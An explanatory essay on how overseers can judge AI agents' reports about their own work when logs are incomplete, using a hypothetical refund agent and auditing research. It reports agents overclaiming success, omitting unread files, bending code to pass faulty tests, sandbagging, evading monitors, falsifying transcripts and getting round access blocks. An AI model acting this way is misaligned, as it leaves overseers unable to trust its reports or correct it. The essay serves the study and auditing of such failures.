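# How overseers should rely on AI system reports whose underlying logs they cannot fully check

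## What do AI systems report, and why can overseers not check all of it?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to do things such as edit files, query a database, send email or issue a payment. When it finishes a task, it usually writes a short account for whoever assigned it. A developer who leaves a coding agent running comes back to a message listing the files it changed and the tests it ran, and may read little else. Companies also make claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email", in product documentation, answers to buyers and incident reports. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that other people may later need to check those claims, often with little to check them against.

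A *report* is a statement by an AI system about what it did, found or was told, written for someone who was not watching. A *record* is any stored trace of what happened, and a *log* is a record that software makes automatically as events occur. For an agent, that software is usually the *harness*, the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. A *transcript* is the record of one run, with the agent's text, its tool calls and their results. An *overseer* is anyone who must decide whether to accept a report, such as someone at the company operating the agent, an audit firm or a regulator.

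Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, and compared the agents' final messages with the logs. The comparison means something because the agent writes the message but does not compose the log. A language model split the messages into about 20,600 separate claims. Roughly 62% described actions, 32% described outcomes, and 5% described things the agent had not done. Those last claims are few but awkward. To confirm "I did not modify the config", a checker needs a log with no entry touching that file, and also a reason to think the log would have had one. (The messages mentioned only about one logged action in eleven, which is not in itself a fault in a summary.)

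### A month of refunds

A hypothetical retailer lets an AI agent handle customer refunds. Company policy requires a person to approve each refund above $500 before the money goes out. In one month the agent handles 40,000 refunds, including 2,000 above $500. At the end of the month it reports that a person approved every refund above $500.

That sentence covers 2,000 events, and a single *exception*, a large refund that nobody approved, makes it false. It is also a claim that something did not happen (no large refund went out unapproved), so it has the same problem as the claim about the config file.

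### From the agent to the regulator

The agent writes its sentence from whatever text is in the model's context at the time. That text might include the approvals themselves. It might instead contain only a summary of earlier work, or the instruction that large refunds need approval, from which the model infers that they were approved. The harness stores and delivers the sentence without checking it. The harness's log may have its own "approved" field, but Zhao notes that agents often record their own approvals, in which case the field only repeats the agent's claim.

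An operations manager at the retailer copies the sentence into a monthly statement of controls. If she asks the developer that built the agent, the developer can explain how the approval step works, but that explanation cannot establish whether the step ran on each refund that month. An auditor confirms that the statement agrees with a log export the retailer prepared. The regulator reads the auditor's letter. The claim now appears in several documents by different people, and a reader could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation, even though possibly nobody has looked at a single approval.

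An uncertain claim can also be recorded as fact when it passes from one step to the next. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the example of an agent that is told "someone said" Alice was promoted. The memory system stores, as plain fact, that Alice became an administrator on 3 August, and a later step reads this and grants her access she never had. Kwon ran a checking tool on mem0, a memory store for agents, and it flagged 5 of 8 entries made from hedged, second-hand remarks. The sample is tiny, and about one in four of the tool's flags on real output is a false alarm. Kwon also found that the problem was rare in business email, so how much it matters for refunds probably depends on whether approvals arrive through a form or through chat with shop staff.

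Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Agents* that people routinely copy agents' output into emails, tickets and other reports, which removes the data on how it was produced. When several vendors' systems share the work, each vendor may hold only part of the trace.

A real chain of this kind ran from OpenAI to the Australian public in 2026. On 18 June, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learnt of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* adds that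 someone checks that inbox only once a day. The Prime Minister told the public about two weeks after the email, some three months after the model accessed the data.

### Why the records run short

An overseer anywhere along such a chain can stop relying on other people's statements and ask for the records, but may then face four obstacles.

Some events never enter a record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor its own refusal. The saved record contains nothing false, but it gives no sign of the gap. Refusals of this sort, for several calls at once or for an argument the harness rejects, went unrecorded in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 as the model.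 Dai and colleagues noticed only because they kept a separate log of the traffic between harness and model. I would not generalise too far from SWE-agent, because it produced nearly all of the 33 records they found that would mislead a reader, out of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses. But approvals are probably missing from other systems' logs too. Nian and colleagues list them, with retries and handoffs between agents, among the things that logs often omit or represent poorly. In the refund case, if a manager approves by telephone, the log looks the same as if she had never approved.

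Other records once existed but have since been lost or changed. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm's agent may email an attachment to an outsider only under a permission that a person has approved on a separate server. For one email, the agent's log lists no permission, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. Zhao judges it *undecidable* whether the email was permitted, because the surviving records are consistent with either answer. Calling the email a violation would be an error, since the permission may well have existed. Changes to a log that leave no trace can put an overseer in much the same position, and protection against them is uncommon. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed made tampering detectable.

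Some records exist intact, but whoever holds them does not release them. A developer may regard its prompts and tools as trade secrets, a transcript may contain customers' personal details, and a detailed log can help an attacker. Outsiders also lacked the records in the Medicare case, whatever the reason. The Prime Minister said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI said that its models had taken unintended actions, but did not identify them. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that neither party had released the agent's activity logs. Archived copies of the website suggested that the portal's own code sent visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have gone where the site directed it. The logs could probably show which requests the agent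 made and in what order, but outsiders had only the two official accounts and the archived pages.

Finally, there may be too much to read. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contain 2,692,480 transcript turns. At ten seconds a turn, one person would need about 7,500 hours to read them, or nearly four working years. In the refund case, spending five minutes on each of the 2,000 approvals would take 167 hours a month, which is about one full-time job. This assumes that the right 2,000 can be identified from the log. A $900 refund paid as two of $450 would be among the other 38,000. An overseer can have another AI system read the logs, but must then judge that system's report as well.

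The right remedy depends on which of these obstacles an overseer faces. Extra staff and faster reading tools help when there are too many logs to read. A contract or a court order can give overseers access to withheld records, but it cannot restore an hour of deleted logs or recover a refusal that the harness never recorded.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

Suppose the retailer does hand over its log, and it contains this entry: refund 31207, $840, approved by J. Ortiz, 14:02. The harness has signed the entry and linked it into a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from text, and it changes if the text changes. Each entry in a hash chain contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so editing an entry later breaks the links after it. The auditor checks the signature and the chain and finds both valid.

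Now suppose Ortiz rejected this refund at 13:50, and at 14:02 the agent submitted it again, received no answer, and filled in the approval field itself. The harness keeps only the last attempt at each refund, so the rejection is not in the log.

The entry has *integrity*, meaning that nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. The record lacks *completeness*, which would require every relevant event to be there, including the rejection. And the entry is false, since Ortiz approved nothing. The signature check did its job correctly; it tests for changes after writing and for nothing else. (The properties come apart the other way as well. If a clerk correctly notes every approval in an ordinary spreadsheet, the record is complete and true, and anyone with access could alter it tomorrow.)

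Dai and colleagues tried this on a working system by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent. They then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also searched sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it. A language model read the source code for this search, so the result calls for some caution, though a second vendor's model also found no framework that met the standard.

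### How much a report should change a belief

An overseer who cannot check everything still has the report, and can ask how strong a piece of evidence it is. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It feeds into Bayes' rule, which for a claim and a report reads

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{false})}$$

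The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the one before it is the odds the overseer would have given in advance.

Suppose the refund agent writes "all approved" in every month when that is true and in 90% of the months when it is false. Suppose also that the overseer is 90% confident in the claim before reading the report. Out of 1,000 months, the claim is true in 900, and the agent writes "all approved" in all of them. It is false in the other 100, and the agent writes "all approved" in 90 of those. The overseer therefore reads "all approved" in 990 months, and it is true in 900 of them, or 90.9%. Reading the report raises the overseer's confidence by less than one percentage point.

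The figure that does the work is how often the agent writes "all approved" when it is false:

| "All approved" in false months | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 90% | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 94.7% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 98.9% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

In the top row, the report is no evidence for the claim, even if the claim is usually true and the agent is therefore right nine times in ten. A report is useful only to the extent that the agent would have written something different if the claim were false, so a good track record in months when nothing went wrong is very weak evidence that the agent's reports are reliable. An agent can be in the top row without deceiving anyone. If it cannot see the approval system and infers approval from the policy, it will write the same sentence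 whether or not approval was given that month.

Unwelcome reports behave quite differently. This agent always writes "all approved" when that is true, so if it writes instead that 17 refunds went out without approval, the overseer can conclude that the claim is false. (The count of 17 could still be wrong.)

The same reasoning applies to records. Zhao proves that if two possible histories of a month leave exactly the same records, and the claim holds in only one of them, any checking rule that never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable" in both. If the two kinds of month are equally likely to leave those records, the likelihood ratio is 1, however long the records are. An overseer also cannot simply multiply the ratio for a report by the ratio for a log that agrees with it, unless the two could have disagreed. If the agent fills in the log's approval field from the same text it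 uses for its report, someone who has read the report learns nothing more from that field.

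## How accurate are AI systems' accounts of their own work?

Measuring how often agents misreport their work requires a second account of that work. Most of the measurements come from coding agents, for which developers have published thousands of logs. The figures apply to a refund agent only by analogy.

Suppose the refund agent planned to look up each order, ask a manager about the large ones, and then pay. In the last week of the month the managers were slow to answer, and the agent paid 40 large refunds without asking. If it reports the total paid but doesn't mention approvals, that is an omission. If it writes that a manager approved all 2,000, that is a false statement. It might also describe its work as looking up orders, obtaining approval and paying, although it followed that plan for only the first three weeks. This third error is drift towards the plan. The errors overlap, since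 an account that drifts usually contains something false, but researchers measure them in different ways and have had much more success with some than with others.

### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 355,942 tool calls in sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection. They measured omission as the share of calls in the log that matched no claim in the agent's final message. They matched each claim to at most one call, using the file name or command if the claim gave one, and a language model's help in most other cases. Omission averaged 90.6% over the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, so on average about one action in eleven matched a claim.

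They also measured recoverability, meaning how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing and running commands. They compared each list with the log and gave it an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect list and falls when the list contains wrong items or misses real ones. The scores averaged 0.20, with a median of 0.14.

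These numbers look worse than they are, because a short report would score about this badly even if it had no errors. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report contained four claims. Four accurate claims about 59 calls give an omission rate of 93% and, if the reader lists four correct actions, an F1 of 0.13.

For an overseer, the more useful finding is that neither number varied much with how the session went. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and recoverability did not correlate with how far the agent had departed from its plan. An overseer therefore can't infer trouble from a thin report or take much reassurance from a fuller one.

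### Reports that follow the plan

To measure drift, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of action types. LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They then computed

$$\text{divergence}=1-\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|},\qquad \text{drift}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)-\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

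Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads twice, edits twice and never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps happened, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported actions are in the plan but only one is in the log, so drift is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The paper's own name for drift is "repair".

In the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. Median drift was exactly zero, and drift was positive in 38.7% of sessions. But drift rose as the work diverged from the plan (correlation 0.55). Reports tracked the log when agents had followed their plans, but leaned towards the plan when agents had abandoned it.

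Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so drift cannot be above zero. In general, drift cannot exceed divergence multiplied by |*P*|/|*R*|, so its maximum rises with divergence. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this does not remove the problem. Shuffling the reports between sessions and measuring again would show how much of the effect is real. Until someone does that, drift is a plausible finding of uncertain size. It also concerns only the order and kind of actions, not whether the stated outcomes were true.

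### False statements

The same study was much less successful at counting false statements. When simple matching rules could not classify a claim, a language model judged whether the log supported it. To check the model, the researchers coded 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its judgments.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

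The model and the human coder agreed on 55 of 99 claims, only a little better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the model's errors were in accepting unsupported claims. The coder found no support for 37 of the 66 claims the model accepted. One claim the coder rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

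The model classified 35.3% of claims in the whole corpus as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude only that this figure is probably too low, because the model was such a lenient judge. The human coder found 64% of a 99-claim sample unsupported, but that rate doesn't generalize because the researchers chose the sample to cover each of the model's verdict categories, not to represent the corpus. An unsupported claim may also be true, since tests that nobody ran might well have passed. Overseers who plan to have one AI system check another's reports risk underestimating how many claims are unsupported if the checker is lenient.

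*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports, each from a different, randomly chosen SWE-chat session. One author compared every claim with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or that went beyond what they established. The paper's published accuracy scores imply that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful.

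To see what forms these errors take, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request had not changed. Another reported that a fix was deployed and healthy, but the service, though healthy, was still running the old version. In both cases the agent had done real work and the checks had passed, but confirming this would not have shown an overseer whether the changes had reached the right repository or the running service.

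Yang and colleagues also built an automated checker on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were right. The same model with only a plain request to find unfaithful claims caught 60%. So the lenient judge in the other study does not show that AI checkers must fail, only that they need testing against people first. (These scores measure agreement with the annotators on logs that both could read. They say nothing about events missing from the logs.)

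The largest of these studies, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories for moments when a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. A language model extracted candidate episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

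That figure is a share of complaints, so it should not be read as an error rate for reports. It amounts to about 3,600 objections in 20,574 sessions, many of which contained several reports. Yang and colleagues searched individual reports for problems and found them in more than a third. They used a stricter standard than a developer would when complaining, but the gap still suggests that most unfaithful claims draw no complaint. Where the conversation showed an episode being resolved, the agent had corrected itself unprompted only 3% of the time.

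Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting grew as a share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became rarer per message. The growth was not statistically significant within code-editor sessions alone or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions have more misreporting and became more common over the period, so the overall rise may come largely from the shift toward command-line sessions.

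These three studies all draw on SWE-chat, so they are not independent. Most SWE-chat sessions used one product, Claude Code, and every developer had agreed to public logging.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. With so few reports, the true error rate for admissions could still be several per cent, but the pattern fits the earlier argument that an unwelcome report deserves more belief than a welcome one.

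### Reports on work that fell short

The rates so far cover both good and bad work. An overseer needs to know what agents write when something has gone wrong, and two experiments measured that directly.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for instance to audit a billing service for security faults, and to say how they had scoped their reviews. The tasks were feasible and the files fitted in each model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model, but agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152.

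Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew to look further.

In *Truthgate*, a preprint by a single author at a company, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass. A model could therefore pass only by cheating. Models did so in 55 cases, each time by making their code fit the faulty test. They mentioned this while working in 2 of those cases. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the model had changed, why, and anything the user should know, all 55 reports disclosed the cheating.

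If agents that did the work properly never confess to a fault they do not have, these counts give the likelihood ratio of a report that mentions no problem:

| Account | Known fault | Disclosed | Likelihood ratio if no problem is mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final response (Smyth and colleagues) | A file left unread | 152 of 774 | 1.24 |
| Text written during the task (Ghosh) | Code bent to fit a faulty test | 2 of 55 | 1.04 |
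| Report requested afterwards (Ghosh) | The same | 55 of 55 | About 15 or more |

The last figure uses the lower end of a 95% interval, since disclosure in all 55 cases does not prove that the agent would disclose in a 56th. In the file reviews, the agent opened every file in 32% of all runs and in 37% of the runs where it admitted no gap, so an overseer would have learned almost nothing from the reports about whether a review was complete.

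Several differences between the experiments may explain why requested reports did so much better in one than in the other. Two of Ghosh's models usually wrote no text while working, so their silence was partly due to format. Ghosh also requested the report after the task was over, and asked about a single deliberate act that was plainly visible in the model's context. An unread file or a missing approval leaves no such trace, so an agent can notice it only by comparing what it did with what it should have done. The models differed too, so these explanations remain guesses.

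The file reviews were also deliberately demanding, and Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found much better behaviour on small coding jobs that offered a tempting shortcut. Each of the 14 agent configurations was run 12 times. Most had no runs in which they both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and the worst had two. With so few runs, though, an agent that did this 22% of the time would still show no cases about once in twenty.

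### Training models to confess

If a model gives better answers about its work when asked a separate question, a developer can train it to answer that question honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got for the answer and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

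*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to confess might work even with a judge that the model can fool. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, honesty still earns more reward on average as long as the judge verifies a true admission more than half the time. Verifying an admission is usually easy, because the model can point to what it did.

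OpenAI tested the idea by training a model to write sentences of set lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting to score them. The model learned to print the required word count after each sentence whether or not the count was correct, and the judge increasingly accepted this. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, which became more accurate during training until the model admitted nearly every failure.

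OpenAI's headline error rate is 4.4%, which is the probability, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, that the model both broke an instruction and did not confess. An overseer wants to know the share of violations that go unconfessed, which is 4.4% divided by the rate of violations. That share is about 9% if the model broke instructions in half the tests, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

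Most missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. This reflects well on the model's honesty but is of limited help to the retailer, because a refund agent that inferred approval from the policy would list "a person must approve refunds above $500" and sincerely mark it as satisfied.

Barak and colleagues found that after a newer round of training, models that had misbehaved were more likely to say so plainly, whereas before it they had often professed uncertainty. Results worsened on one test, which concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, in this case because a high score would have stopped its deployment. More confessions fell short on this test after training, and most of those admitted the wrong answers without giving the motive. Barak and colleagues call such cases borderline,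 but for an auditor the motive may be the most important part. They also concede that a model may answer honestly about every rule it is asked about and still not volunteer a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, grants that honesty is probably easier for today's models but doubts that this will last. An admission of a fault is easy to verify, but a claim that the work is fine is as hard to verify as the work itself. As models get better at predicting which false denials will go undetected, the advantage of honesty shrinks. The weak-judge experiment does not resolve this objection, because a printed word count is easy to expose once someone points it out.

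### Does the stated reasoning match what drove the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer who distrusts the final report might look there for a more accurate account. The standard way to test whether the reasoning is accurate is to put a hint in the question and examine the cases where the hint changed the answer. If the reasoning in those cases never mentions the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer.

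*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and others in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of twelve models with published weights, which found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. The two studies tested different models, so the higher figures do not show that faithfulness improved. Young found that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. In another 2026 experiment cited in the paper, training that rewarded only correct final answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points and left accuracy unchanged, which suggests one cause of the differences between training methods.

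For the newest models, OpenAI reports a related quantity called monitorability. It defines this in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document on tests and risks released with the model in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the definition as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The card reports "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, as The Stack notes in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. It also reports significantly lower monitorability than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

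OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them. The overview also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor finds nothing wrong in Astra's reasoning, Astra may therefore be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more of the model's misbehaviour.

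Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped Transformer design, in which the network passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. That risk is one of the stronger arguments for confessions, which worked in OpenAI's experiments even when the model had written no reasoning. But confessions cannot yet replace the chain of thought. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions instead, it did worse in many of the tests, though those tests mostly concerned hidden influences such as hints, not wrongdoing.

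### When the system has something to hide

Why ordinary reports go wrong determines whether accuracy on ordinary tasks extends to cases where an agent has something to hide. Agents may misreport because they lose track of long jobs, in which case better memory and better questions should help everywhere, including in the cases that matter most. But if training has rewarded them more for reporting success than for reporting failure, their reports will be least accurate when they have failed.

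Optimists can point to the 55 cheats that the models disclosed when simply asked, despite having an apparent reason to hide them. Confession training also encouraged disclosure, including on tests for scheming. Most of the errors that Yang and colleagues catalogued look like overconfident accounts of real work.

Past attempts to stop AI systems from misreporting their work have held up poorly. Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. Smyth and colleagues also report that developers acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviours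 found in coding work, and Anthropic says in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them.

Ghosh's models also had no evident reason to lie, since the task was over and nobody had penalised earlier admissions. *AuditBench* (2026), by contrast, trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained some of them not to admit it. Those versions confessed less often, even on questions they had not seen in training. Willingness to confess therefore depends on training, and a developer can reduce it, perhaps without meaning to, if its graders mark down reports of failure. Because the researchers planted both the behaviour and the reluctance, the result does not show that commercial models are hiding anything.

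AI agents have also concealed their actions outside such experiments. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified parts of their own transcripts. Accurate reports on routine refunds are therefore weak evidence that the retailer's agent reported accurately on the week when managers stopped answering. The retailer could test this better by deliberately withholding approval for some refunds in a copy of the system that makes no real payments, then counting how often the agent mentions those refunds in its monthly report.

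## What must be settled before a report can be checked at all?

The retailer's auditor has to know what counts as an approval before she opens a log. The agent reported that a person approved every refund above $500, but it didn't define "approved". A manager might approve thirty refunds with one click, say yes by telephone, or approve $600 on an order for which the agent then refunds $900. If two auditors treat these cases differently, they could read the same complete records and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

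Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim (which must be obtainable and each have a named writer), and the rule for turning those records into a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it doesn't specify these things. An auditable claim may still go unresolved if someone loses a record.

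The parties have to agree on all this before anyone reads the records. If the retailer looks first and finds 1,940 approvals in its approval system and 60 chat messages reading "ok", it will be tempted to decide that the chat messages count as approvals.

Some policies are hard to handle this way. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a machine could check from recorded fields, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval. They leave open the problem of checking rules that depend on what words mean in context, such as a rule against revealing anything that might identify a customer.

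### What auditors ask before accepting a job

Zhao adapted these elements from professional auditing. *ISAE 3000 Revised*, issued by the international auditing standards board (IAASB), covers checks on statements other than historical financial accounts. Before accepting such a job, a practitioner must establish that the subject matter is appropriate, that the criteria are suitable and available to the report's users, and that she can expect to obtain the evidence she needs. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If these preconditions are missing and cannot be met, she must decline unless the law requires her to go ahead, in which case her report must not refer to the standard.

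In Zhao's version, the policy supplies the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. A retailer's in-house refund rule can serve as the criteria. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, accepts criteria written for a single engagement if they suit that engagement's purpose. But everyone the auditor addresses her report to must be able to see the criteria, so a confidential refund policy limits who can receive the report.

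Zhao leaves out materiality, the principle that lets auditors disregard errors too small to matter to a reader. An auditor of the retailer's accounts might well disregard three unapproved refunds in 2,000, but under Zhao's rule a single one refutes the claim. That rule is right for a claim that managers approved "every" large refund. A retailer that wants some tolerance should instead claim, for instance, that managers approved at least 99% of them.

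### One claim and five states of evidence

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in some set met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one genuine action in scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

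In Zhao's worked example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a *grant*, a permission issued by an authorization server, that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. The auditor can ask for the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

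| State | Evidence | Verdict | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | March claim undecidable | Records of the emails themselves |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree, and a user approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied | The same match for every other email |
| C | For another email, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted | Nothing more is needed |
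| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable | The lost log |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Fourth email undecidable | A gateway field showing who sent it |

State A is roughly what the retailer gets if it asks the agent's developer how approvals work.

In state E, the agent's log has a valid signature and hash chain but is missing an email. The agent may have sent the email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server holds no grant for this email, so the March claim is false if the agent sent it. If an employee sent it, the email is irrelevant to the claim. An auditor can't call the gap a violation on these records, because the gateway recorded only the shared account, which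 is consistent with either sender.

State C is more debatable than it appears in the table. A user called Alvarez apparently clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and many people would say that this means a person approved the email. Zhao replies that the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so it shows only that the interface logged an event under Alvarez's account. That is a good reason for P-7 to require a grant, but the firm's original sentence never mentioned grants, so the verdict on State C depends partly on the rewriting. The rewriting also made the claim easier to satisfy by dropping emails without attachments and accepting one approval for a batch of documents. Because of these changes, nobody should quote a verdict on the March claim as a verdict on the firm's sentence.

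Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log of state D, the earlier example of undecidability, as a separate record-keeping failure. Otherwise, an operator who suspected a violation would do better to lose the log than to hand it over.

Zhao invented all of these records for teaching, and nobody has yet tested the method on a working system. A test would plant known violations, delete fields or whole records, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

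### Why a clean log cannot prove the claim

The March claim would need a lot of evidence to be supported, and Zhao's central argument explains why. It builds on the result from the opening section about months that leave the same records. For the refunds, it runs as follows:

1. The auditor reads only the agent's log, which lists 2,000 large refunds, each with an approval.
2. In one possible month, those were all the large refunds and managers approved every one, so the claim is true.
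3. In another possible month, everything went the same way, except that the agent also paid a $700 refund that nobody approved and left it out of the log. The claim is false.
4. The auditor sees the same log in both months, so her rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second month and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
5. Nothing here depends on what the log contains. For any log that fits a true claim, there is another possible month with one more hidden refund. A rule that never errs can therefore never return "supported" from such a log.

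Signatures don't help, because the hidden refund has no entry to sign. Zhao shows that they still don't help if an outsider keeps dated copies of whatever the agent submits. A record that the hidden refund would have changed can expose it. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a second log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications that the hash chain had missed.

This argument is about proof, so the agent's log can still be useful evidence. Suppose that in one in ten of the months when the claim is false, the agent hides every unapproved refund, and in the rest it logs at least one honestly. A clean log then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which is enough for some purposes. But the one-in-ten figure has to come from outside the log, for example from tests with planted unapproved refunds.

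### One exception is enough

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the payment processor's records show that the agent paid a $700 refund, and a complete log of approvals has no approval for it, the claim is false regardless of the other 1,999 refunds. The auditor can conclude this even if most of the month's records are missing.

She still needs one record, the approvals log, to be complete, because the violation is a missing approval and a gap in the log would look the same. But the log only needs to be complete for the period when someone could have approved that refund. To support the claim, she needs a record of every payment in the month and an approval for each large refund.

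### Coverage, approval and completeness

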